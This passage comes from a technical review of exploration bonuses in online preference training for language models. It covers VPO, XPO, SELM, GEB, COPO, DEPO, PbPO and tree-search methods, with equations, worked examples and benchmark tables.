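In the first, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The reference model gives all three equal probability, and the calibration policy puts most of its weight on the best answer. VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, so there is a 44 per cent chance that the first pair omits the best answer. If it does, the learner can assign the other two much higher rewards than the calibration answer, and it almost entirely stops producing the best answer. It then keeps comparing the two bad answers, which provides no information about the best one.

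With probability at least 16 per cent, every policy after the first stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest allowed reward. For $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and over $10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. Li and Yan note that OpenAI's InstructGPT reportedly worked best with a $\beta$ of about 0.01 or 0.02. The example requires a calibration policy that favours the best answer, which is unlikely when calibration uses answers that have lost comparisons. But it shows that the huge constant in VPO's regret bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

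Drawing the second response from the reference model, as XPO does in theory, avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes an answer with reward 0, while two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both rare answers beat the common one almost every time, so the labels provide little information about which rare answer is better. Li and Yan prove that if the rare answers are rare enough, the learner can stay at least 0.01 below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds with probability at least 1/64. The shortfall is small, and the result is compatible with XPO's guarantee, which also weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

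To fix this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and recalibrate on the latest policy in every round. The opponent then improves along with the learner, so comparisons stay close enough to be informative. The resulting regret bound has no exponential factors, but it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of arms, so it is useless for a bandit whose arms are whole reasoning paths.

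### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues instead start from a condition that any optimistic bonus $B$ should satisfy:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)} \left( \frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} \right) < 0$$

Here $\pi_s$ is how often the policies used so far would have sampled a response. The inner derivative measures how the bonus pushes that response's probability. The condition requires this push to be less favourable the more often those policies would have sampled the response.

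Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ directly, so Li and colleagues replace it with the reference model. This is a substantial simplification because UCB1's bonus for an arm shrinks each time the learner tries it, but a response that the reference model rarely writes still counts as unfamiliar after judges have evaluated it a hundred times, unless training updates the reference model.

The implemented SELM and XPO terms pass this test. Up to a positive factor, their push on a response is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which is more strongly downward when the reference model assigns the response a higher probability. For VPO the push is $-\pi_{\text{cal}}/\pi$. If the calibration policy is fixed independently of the reference model, this push does not depend on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the derivative is zero and VPO fails the strict condition. Li and colleagues nevertheless count VPO as a case of their framework.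 VPO meets the condition if the calibration answers are mostly ones the reference model often generates.

The framework, called the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), puts a reward that depends on the reference model inside the original formula, to offset the pull of the divergence. After simplification, the bonus is

$$B = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big]$$

where $f$ defines the divergence and $u$ is now a function that the designer chooses, no longer the probability ratio. If $u$ depends only on $\pi$, it is enough that $u$ decreases as $\pi$ rises and stays above $s$. Under the usual KL penalty, the expression in brackets reduces to $u - 1$.

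The simplest choice is $u = 2 - \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes the bonus equal, apart from a constant, to

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

The push on each response is $-\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its derivative with respect to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $-\beta$, so the condition holds. If the reference model gives the familiar response a probability of 90 per cent and the unfamiliar one 10 per cent, the downward push under a 50-50 policy is nine times as strong on the familiar response. The sum of $\pi\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the two responses is 0.82 if the policy matches the reference model, 0.50 for the 50-50 policy and 0.18 if the policy reverses the reference probabilities. The bonus grows as this sum shrinks, so maximising it moves probability towards the unfamiliar response.

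Li and colleagues also test $u = 1/\pi$ and a version based on the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Setting $u = 1 - \log \pi$ reproduces the term used in SELM and XPO, so GEB extends those methods and gives their loss a new justification.

The new linear and reciprocal bonuses are difficult to use with long responses. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. The linear bonus then has almost no gradient, while the $1/\pi$ in the reciprocal bonus is about $3 \times 10^{150}$. Yet Li and colleagues report weights of 50 for the linear bonus and 0.05 for the reciprocal one in their mathematics runs. Weights of this size suggest that the code rescales the probabilities, perhaps by averaging over tokens. If so, the theorem doesn't describe the trained loss exactly. The logarithm in SELM and XPO avoids this problem.

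The training also departs from the theorem because Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. They argue that this preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in regions of low reference probability. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on, so if rejected responses were the unfamiliar ones, it would discourage exploration. Restricting the bonus to rejected responses raised win rates by 0.1 to 2.6 points, but some of this gain may come from penalising wrong or inferior answers more heavily.

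### Results on chat

The intended effect appears in a small bandit with 1,000 arms, each with its own adjustable weight, where the reference policy rarely picks the best arm. Over 5,000 updates with 32 preference pairs each, DPO settled on a worse arm, while all three versions of GEB put most of their probability on the best one. Separate weights make this problem easier than training a language model, where every update also changes other responses.

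For the language model tests, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. All the methods used the same training procedure and differed only in the loss. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual KL penalty:

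| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, linear | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

SELM, XPO and VPO, the three earlier methods, each beat DPO on one model and lose to it on the other. The best version of GEB leads the best earlier method by 1.29 points on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but the best version differs between the two models. Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times, and the standard deviations under the KL penalty were between 0.9 and 1.3 points. They did not repeat the runs for the three earlier methods, so leads of this size do not establish that GEB is better than them.

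The evidence that GEB beats DPO is stronger. Across two models, three divergences and three versions of GEB, 13 of 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. In three of the four tests with other divergences, the original formula without calibration did 1.2 to 3.6 points worse than the same training with no bonus. This fits the claim that the formula pulls models back towards familiar responses.

Exploration should also change what the models write. In the last round, the GEB models produced more responses that had low probability under the reference model. However, their distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, was close to DPO's. For single words it was 0.0189 under DPO and at most 0.0192 under GEB, and for four-word sequences it was 0.8418 and at most 0.8448. The linear version of GEB scored slightly below DPO on two-word and three-word sequences.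 Distinct-n measures wording, so it could miss a new line of reasoning expressed in ordinary phrases, but these figures provide very little evidence of greater variety.

After this chat training, the Llama model scored 67.6 with DPO and between 68.4 and 71.0 with GEB on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The GEB version with the highest MATH-500 score was slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval.

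### A test on hard mathematics problems

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained directly on mathematics. They started with about 17,000 problems and sampled two solutions to each from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed every problem that the model solved at least once, which left about 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each preference pair consisted of one correct and one wrong response.

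This filter removes easy problems but does not guarantee that correct solutions to the rest are rare. A problem that the model solves 30 per cent of the time still has a 49 per cent chance of remaining. The pairs also require at least one correct solution, so a problem with no known correct solution provides no training signal, whatever the bonus.

Li and colleagues measured pass@16 on MATH-500 and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

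| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB, linear | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

The average gain is 4.9 to 5.8 points, well above that in the chat experiments. Li and colleagues describe the improvement on OlympiadBench and AIME as more than 6 per cent. All three versions gained more than 6 percentage points on OlympiadBench, but the linear version gained only 5.0 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so gains of 5.0 to 6.3 points mean solving between one and a half and two more problems.

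These are the most encouraging results for an optimism term on reasoning, but they don't show how the term helped. Li and colleagues do not report pass@1 for these runs, so the gain could come from greater variety alone. They also don't give the starting model's scores, so it is unclear whether GEB taught the model to solve new problems or only prevented a decline that DPO caused. The comparison also omits SELM, XPO and VPO. Since the SELM and XPO term is a case of GEB, it might have produced a similar gain.

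## Estimating novelty from past preference data

SELM, XPO and GEB estimate how unfamiliar a response is from its probability alone, so they do not track how often judges have already evaluated it. Several newer methods work more like UCB1, using a record of past responses to estimate how well explored a new one is.

### Why exact counts fail for text

UCB1's bonus depends on how often the learner has pulled an arm. For long responses, that count is almost always zero, because two solutions that differ by one comma are different arms. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the chance of generating exactly the same response again is about $10^{-23}$. Nearly every new response therefore gets the same maximum bonus, which doesn't help the learner choose between them.

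A pseudo-count extends an ordinary count to items the learner has not seen before. A response that closely resembles 50 earlier ones should have a pseudo-count near 50. The exploration bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the pseudo-count.

Early methods computed pseudo-counts from a density model, which assigns a probability to each item. An item's pseudo-count is 1 if one more update on it doubles its probability, and 10 if the update raises its probability by 10 per cent. But *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) points out that this works only if the item's probability rises with every repeat and the model updates exactly once per visit, which rules out ordinary training in batches.

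### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues instead estimate counts from random labels. Each time the learner sees an item, it flips $d$ coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the item. The flips don't depend on the item, so the network's best prediction for an item seen $n$ times is the average of its $n$ labels. For each coin, the expected square of that average is $1/n$.

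With $n = 3$, the three flips agree a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 1 or −1. Otherwise the average is 1/3 or −1/3. The expected square is $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac13$. Using 20 coins and averaging their squares gives an estimate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The bonus for an item $s$ follows from the network's output $f(s)$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\|f(s)\|^2}{d}}$$

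A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so similar items share their counts. But the output for an item unlike anything in the training data tends to be close to zero. This implies a huge count, so the bonus disappears where it should be largest. Lobel and colleagues correct for this by adding the output of a frozen random network, so that new items start with a pseudo-count of about 1.

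In a maze shown as images, their network accurately recovered the true visit counts, while a density model gave the same bonus to places visited once and places visited 25 times. They also found that when the record is short, old items often look new again once they drop out of it.

### The elliptical bonus

Another approach represents each response by its list of features, $h$, and measures how well past responses cover the direction in which $h$ points:

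$$b(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

The sum runs over past responses, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix (without centring or averaging), and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. Many methods use the square root of $b$.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the learner has tried nine responses with features (1, 0). The matrix $\Sigma$ then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another response with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/10, one with features (0, 1) gets 1, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.68. After the learner tries one response with features (0, 1), the bonus for those features falls to 1/2.

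If every item has its own feature, the bonus is $1/(n + \lambda)$, which is nearly the inverse of the item's count $n$. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) therefore describes it as a continuous counterpart of the count-based bonus. Lobel and colleagues show that a linear coin-flip network yields the same formula in expectation, without the $\lambda$.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* takes $h$ from a language model's hidden states, the internal activations it uses to predict the next token. Researchers have also added bonuses based on hidden states to GRPO and used learned counts in tree search.

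Hidden states change as the model trains, which can invalidate the record. If training moved the features of the familiar response from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its bonus would rise from 0.1 to 1, even though the learner had already tried it nine times. Freezing the model that supplies the features prevents this, but the frozen features may not distinguish kinds of reasoning that the policy learns later.

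### COPO

Count-based online preference optimisation (COPO) adds a pseudo-count bonus to online DPO. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, begin by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features $\phi(x, y)$. The preference labels give an estimate of the weights and a region around it that probably contains the true weights. The highest value of a policy within that region is

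$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \xi \sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top (\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1} \bar\phi_\pi}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the estimated KL-penalised value, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $\xi$ sets the width of the region. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ comes from the differences in features between the two responses in each labelled pair. The second term is a UCB bonus in elliptical form.

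Bai and colleagues then replace this term with a count-based one and the estimated value with the DPO loss. COPO maximises

$$-L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x, y) + \lambda}}\right]$$

The new term shifts probability towards responses with low pseudo-counts. If all responses had the same count, the term would be constant and have no effect. SELM's term, by contrast, lowers the probability of the model's latest responses regardless of how many similar ones the model has written.

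Each of the three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model writes one response to each prompt in a new portion of the data, and COPO forms preference pairs in the same way as SELM.
2. A coin-flip network trains on the model's new responses, using the language model's last hidden state as its input.
3. The language model trains on the objective above while the coin-flip network stays fixed. The result becomes the next reference model.

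In the first step, the model always picks the most likely token, so exploration can come only from changes to the policy. Each prompt has only one new response per round, so any pseudo-count above 1 reflects similarity between hidden states.

The regret bound over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and roughly in proportion to the number of features. It also includes a factor that rises exponentially with the maximum length of the reward weight vector, from about 5 for a maximum of 1 to about 150 for a maximum of 5.

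However, the proof has a gap. It bounds the uncertainty about single responses using a result about differences between paired responses. If a policy always produces the same response, every difference is zero, so $\Sigma_D$ never grows and the bonus never shrinks. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate therefore needs a further assumption about how the learner chooses its pairs. The bound also doesn't apply to the trained system, which uses learned counts in place of fixed features.

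Bai and colleagues used the same starting models and benchmarks as SELM. The table gives scores after each of the three rounds:

| Starting model and method | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Reasoning (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 20.53, 22.12, 22.19 | 45.5, 44.9, 43.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, COPO | 26.43, 27.21, 26.91 | 46.8, 46.7, 47.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 30.89, 33.91, 33.17 | 78.5, 79.4, 80.1 |
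| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO | 33.68, 34.30, 35.54 | 79.1, 79.3, 80.2 |

On chat, COPO finishes 4.7 points ahead of DPO with Zephyr and 2.4 points ahead with Llama. But its lead was even larger after the first round, when the new responses still came from the starting model, so that early lead can't come from better exploration in earlier rounds.

One possible explanation is that COPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the baselines updated the whole model. Bai and colleagues tested three values of $\alpha$ but not zero, so their results do not separate the effect of the bonus from that of LoRA.

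The results are more encouraging in a test with only 20 per cent of the preference data, where COPO's chat lead over DPO grew from 1.7 points after the first round to 3.6 after the third. This is what one would expect if exploration made up for missing data. In the last Zephyr round with the full data, responses became about 5 per cent longer and the length-corrected score fell. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus favours longer text because it differs from earlier responses.

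On reasoning, COPO avoided the decline that DPO caused in Zephyr, but it ended slightly below the starting score of 47.2. With Llama, the methods scored almost the same. In both cases, a general ranking model provided the preference labels, so these runs did not train directly on mathematical correctness.

The coin-flip network adds only about 132,000 weights, but it needs the language model's hidden states for every response. COPO freezes the language model while it trains the network, and retrains the network after each round. If the hidden states come from the updated model, counts from different rounds are not directly comparable. Training the network only on the latest responses would also make older ones look new again.

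### Data-dependent exploration

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the elliptical bonus to pairs of responses, which avoids the mismatch in COPO's proof. The method, DEPO, averages a frozen reference model's hidden states over each response and compresses the result to a vector of 512 numbers, $\phi(x, y)$. The feature of a pair is the difference $\psi = \phi(x, y) - \phi(x, y')$. A pair is therefore novel if its responses differ in a way that those in earlier pairs did not, even if each response is familiar on its own.

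DEPO's confidence radius limits how far the estimated difference in reward between the two responses could be from the truth:

$$b = w_t \sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

Here $w_t$ is a width chosen so that the limit holds with high probability. The learner adds $b$ to the predicted difference in reward before converting it to a probability of winning. If the policy predicts a tie, a radius of $b = 1$ raises the optimistic chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent, while $b = 0.1$ raises it to only 52 per cent.

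The theory gives a regret bound that adapts to the data, but apart from logarithmic factors this bound never improves on the worst case. If the pairs cover every feature direction by at least $\gamma$, the exploration part of the adaptive bound grows as $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Because the theory also limits $\psi$ to a length of 1, $\gamma$ can be at most $1/d$. The two expressions are equal at that value, and the adaptive one is larger for any smaller $\gamma$.

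The practical version departs from the theory in two ways. First, computing the bonus exactly requires fresh samples from the policy, so DEPO instead sums over past pairs:

$$\alpha \sum_s \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y'_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_s \mid x_s)} + b_s\right)$$

As written, maximising this term raises the probability of the comparison responses $y'_s$, whereas SELM and XPO lower the probability of such responses.

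Second, DEPO rescales the width so that the typical radius stays near a constant, 0.02 in the main experiments. The practical bonus therefore only ranks pairs by relative novelty, unlike the theoretical bonus, which fades as data accumulate. A radius of 0.02 changes the strength of the update on a typical pair by at most about 2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on chat preferences for three rounds. For the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and labelled each pair by which program passed more tests. They compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, an earlier method whose theoretical bonus has the same form but no radius. These are the scores after the third round:

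| Method | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.14 | 77.38 | 31.24 | 57.6, 14.5, 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 78.41 | 31.01 | 58.4, 15.2, 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.13 | 77.63 | 31.94 | 58.2, 15.0, 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.56 | 78.39 | 32.50 | 62.5, 18.8, 9.7 |

DEPO leads on chat, but it is level with XPO on GSM8K and within 0.1 points of the starting model's 32.40 on GPQA. In programming, measured by pass@1, it leads by about 4 points on easy and medium problems. Its lead over XPO is only 0.3 points on hard problems, where ordinary sampling is least likely to find a solution.

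DEPO's preference pairs were also more varied, covering 81 per cent of the available feature dimensions by one measure, compared with 73 per cent for DPO. This supports the intended mechanism, although the measure uses the same features as the bonus. The radius barely changes a typical update, so it is hard to attribute the gains over POPO to the novelty estimate.

The bookkeeping takes little memory or computation. A 512-by-512 matrix takes about 2 megabytes in double precision, and a standard formula updates its inverse without recomputing it from scratch. The main extra work is running the reference model to obtain hidden states, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how long this takes. Because that model stays frozen, old and new pairs remain comparable throughout training.

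### A confidence set for the reward model

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) separates the search for informative data from the choice of the final policy. Its method, PbPO, uses a second policy, the "enhancer", to collect data. The enhancer ignores reward and maximises the elliptical bonus of the average feature difference between its responses and the previous policy's.

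The main policy then uses a confidence set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every reward model that explains the labels almost as well as the best one:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_{k-1}, r)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$. Suppose two reward models fit the data. One candidate policy improves by 2 under the first model and gets worse by 1 under the second, while another candidate improves by 0.5 under both. An optimistic learner would choose the first candidate, but PbPO chooses the second. The main policy is therefore cautious, and the enhancer explores.

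With fixed linear features, the regret over $K$ rounds grows as $d\sqrt{K}$, multiplied by a factor that can be large when rewards differ widely. Up to that factor and logarithmic terms, this is the best worst-case rate any algorithm can achieve. The regret counts only the main policy's performance, so poor responses from the enhancer do not add to it.

Exact optimisation over the confidence set is impractical for neural networks, so in practice PbPO alternates between updating the policy and updating a reward model, with a penalty for fitting the labels badly. Jia ran 300 rounds of 32 pairs, labelled by GPT-4, and averaged the results over three random seeds. On GSM8K, the version with token-level rewards scored 60.2 per cent with Llama 2 7B, compared with 51.7 for online DPO, and 87.2 per cent with Qwen2-7B, compared with 76.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks,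 PbPO beat online DPO by 8.7 points with Llama 2 7B and 2.4 points with Qwen2-7B. Jia reports no chat benchmarks.

These reasoning gains are much larger than those of COPO or DEPO, but only part of them comes from seeking novelty. Removing the enhancer lowered final performance, but replacing the cautious objective with ordinary reward-model training lowered it more. PbPO also differs from online DPO in several ways, including its separate reward model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of seeking novelty.

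PbPO needs the most compute of the three methods because it trains both a reward model and an enhancer as large as the main policy. Jia gives no running times. The reward model is a single trainable layer on a frozen language model, so its features stay fixed while the policy changes.

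## Preference training on reasoning paths

In most of the experiments so far, a general preference model labelled the pairs. When a program can check final answers, it can instead label pairs of a model's own attempts by marking the correct solution as preferred over the wrong one. Exploration then determines which problems the model can learn from, because a problem yields a pair only if the attempts at it include both a success and a failure.

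### Pairs of whole solutions

The simplest recipe comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. A checker compares the final answers with the known ones, and each pair combines a correct solution with a wrong one.
3. The model trains on the pairs, and the result starts the next round.

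The loss is DPO's with one addition:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on the correct solution $y_w$, which makes that solution more likely. Pang and colleagues found this term crucial. DPO alone can make the correct solution less likely than it was before training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting model as able to tell good reasoning from bad but not necessarily able to write good reasoning.

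This term has the opposite sign to the optimism term in SELM and XPO. The recipe therefore relies on ordinary sampling to find new solutions and then exploits them.

Even so, the gains were large for the time. Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy rose from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Taking the most common answer among 32 samples raised the GSM8K score to 88.7 per cent. Pang and colleagues note that earlier iterative methods had improved chat but had typically done little for reasoning. Variants of the method are still in use, and *LegalDrill* (2026) describes one in which a stronger teacher model can help to generate the pairs.

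As with GRPO, the hardest problems contribute little to training because the model rarely samples a correct solution to them. A pair of whole solutions also does not directly show where the error is in the incorrect one.

### Searching a tree of steps

Tree search addresses the second problem by splitting solutions into steps and comparing different ways to continue from the same point. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which helped the AlphaGo program master the game of Go, repeats four stages:

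1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, follow the highest-scoring step at each branch until reaching a point with no continuations yet.
2. **Expansion.** Let the model write several candidates for the next step.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the value of the new position, for example by completing the solution and checking the answer.
4. **Backup.** Update the visit count and average value of every step along the route.

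The score used in selection is a bandit rule. UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) treats each branching point as a separate bandit. Apart from small constants that avoid dividing by zero, its score for step $a$ after text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the solutions that passed through the step, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the step, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the branching point. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, the formula is UCB1.

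Many systems for language models use a variant called PUCT, which also takes account of the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, write it as

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The bonus still shrinks with each visit, but it is larger for steps to which the model assigns a higher probability. This avoids wasting visits on implausible steps, but it also makes the search less likely to try unusual ones. Because the probability of a long step is tiny, its bonus would almost vanish. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the average probability of the step's tokens.

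Neither rule can select a step that the model did not propose during expansion, so tree search still depends on the model's coverage, although it can make better use of rare good steps once they appear.

### From visit counts to a pair

Suppose a search has completed 16 solutions to a problem, scoring each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as −1. The solutions began with one of three first steps. With $c = 2$, the scores are:

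| First step | Model's probability | Visits | Correct | Average value | UCT score | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.89 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 2.33 | −0.60 |

UCT would try C again because a single failure says little about it. PUCT returns to A because the model considers C unlikely.

Suppose the search uses PUCT, and step A has two continuations, A1 and A2, each with a probability of 0.5. Six of the seven solutions through A1 were correct, while all three through A2 were wrong. Their PUCT scores are 1.11 and −0.21, so the search follows A1, but it reaches a wrong answer. Backup then lowers the average value of A1 from 0.71 to 0.50 and that of A from 0.20 to 0.09.

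If the search stops here, the tree yields a preference pair. The prompt is the question followed by step A, the preferred response is A1 and the rejected response is A2. The DPO loss then applies only to the steps that differ.

This can be better than comparing whole solutions, as the last solution shows. A method that compares whole solutions might pair that failure with the one correct solution through B. Training would then make A1 less likely, even though six of the eight solutions through it were correct.

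But the value of A2 is estimated from only three solutions. If half the solutions through A2 were correct, all three would still fail one time in eight, and the label would be much less reliable than it looks. Selection rules make this worse by sending most visits to promising steps, so the rejected steps tend to have the least data. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy after training dropped noticeably when the search was too short, and that more than 40 iterations generally gave better results.

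### Early methods for step-level training

Several methods from 2024 build pairs in this way, although most of them do not use a bandit rule. In *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024), the model writes ten candidates for each step, rates whether each is likely to help, without a checker, and keeps the best five. Steps on the search's final path become preferred responses, and their discarded alternatives become rejected ones.

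Step-level Value Preference Optimization (SVPO) uses PUCT and checked answers, as in the worked example. It also trains a small value model to predict how promising an unfinished solution is.

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, start from one correct solution to each problem. At each step, they sample up to ten continuations until they have one that succeeds and one that fails. They drop the problem if they can't find both, so this method also learns nothing from problems that ordinary sampling can't solve.

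| Method | Source of pairs | Loss | Models | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Preference Optimization | Steps on and off the path chosen by self-rating | DPO on single steps | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | Up to 4.3 points over the starting model, averaged over seven tests |
| SVPO | Steps with high and low values in a search tree | DPO on single steps, plus two terms involving the value model | DeepSeekMath 7B, Llama 3 8B | 1.7 to 5.9 points over DPO on whole solutions, with DeepSeekMath |
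| Reasoning Paths Optimization | Good and bad continuations of a correct solution | Supervised loss on the correct solution, plus a preference loss based on odds | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Up to 3.1 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on science and mathematics exams, over the best baseline |

These models are now old. The most useful practical result was that searching during training can remove the need to search when answering. Models trained with Chain of Preference Optimization answered without searching, about 57 times faster than a full tree search and with similar accuracy.

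### Better exploration or finer labels

A method that searches for solutions and then trains on their individual steps changes both which solutions it finds and how detailed the labels are. Experiments can separate these effects by keeping the search fixed and varying only the detail of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared Chain of Preference Optimization with supervised training on the best paths from the same kind of search. Adding the rejected steps raised scores by 2.7 points on average. They also tried pairing complete paths, which gave worse results than supervised training on the one test they used. Their explanation is that two paths from a tree often share an opening, whose effects on the DPO loss cancel. The shared text, which made up 28 per cent of the length in that test, therefore received no training signal from those pairs.

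In SVPO's experiments, part of the gain came from the value model. The full method beat whole-solution pairs by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Without the term that ties the policy to the value model, step-level pairs beat whole-solution pairs by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

*Direct Value Optimization* (DVO) provides a broader comparison, in which every method learned from the same trees in the first round. DVO doesn't turn values into pairs at all. It trains the policy so that

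$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \approx r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the text before the step and $V(s')$ is the value after it. In the worked example, the target is about 0.41 for A1 and −1.09 for A2. A preference pair would record only that A1 is better. The table gives accuracy after training:

| Training signal | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K, MATH | Llama 3 70B: GSM8K, MATH |
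|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.6, 22.5 | 85.4, 34.9 |
| Pairs of whole solutions | 75.3, 22.3 | 82.7, 32.6 |
| Pairs of steps | 76.6, 23.3 | 87.7, 36.7 |
| Step values (DVO) | 80.6, 26.5 | 90.7, 40.3 |

Using more of the information in the tree helped both models. This is good evidence that labels matter, although the methods may have explored differently in later rounds, when each had its own policy. Step-level pairs were not always better than whole-solution pairs. With DeepSeekMath, they scored 82.0 on GSM8K, compared with 82.1 for whole-solution pairs.

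The search that produces these labels takes a lot of compute. DVO used up to 80 iterations per problem, with as many as five branches at each point and a depth of eight steps. A fair test of whether tree search explores better than ordinary sampling would let both methods generate the same amount of text.

### Exploration-Driven Optimization

Another approach keeps ordinary sampling and changes the loss to encourage variety. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, adapt the optimism term from VPO and XPO to problems with checkable answers. Their method, EDO, fixes the arbitrary constant in the reward by requiring the average reward under the previous round's policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, to be zero. The same algebra as for VPO then gives a new loss for iterative DPO:

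$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average in the second term equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1} \,\|\, \pi)$, so minimising the loss pushes the policy away from its predecessor, while the DPO part still keeps it near the reference model. Li and colleagues call this version ED-iDPO. SELM's experiments had already used the previous policy in this way, so Li and colleagues mainly add checked answers and an extension to GRPO.

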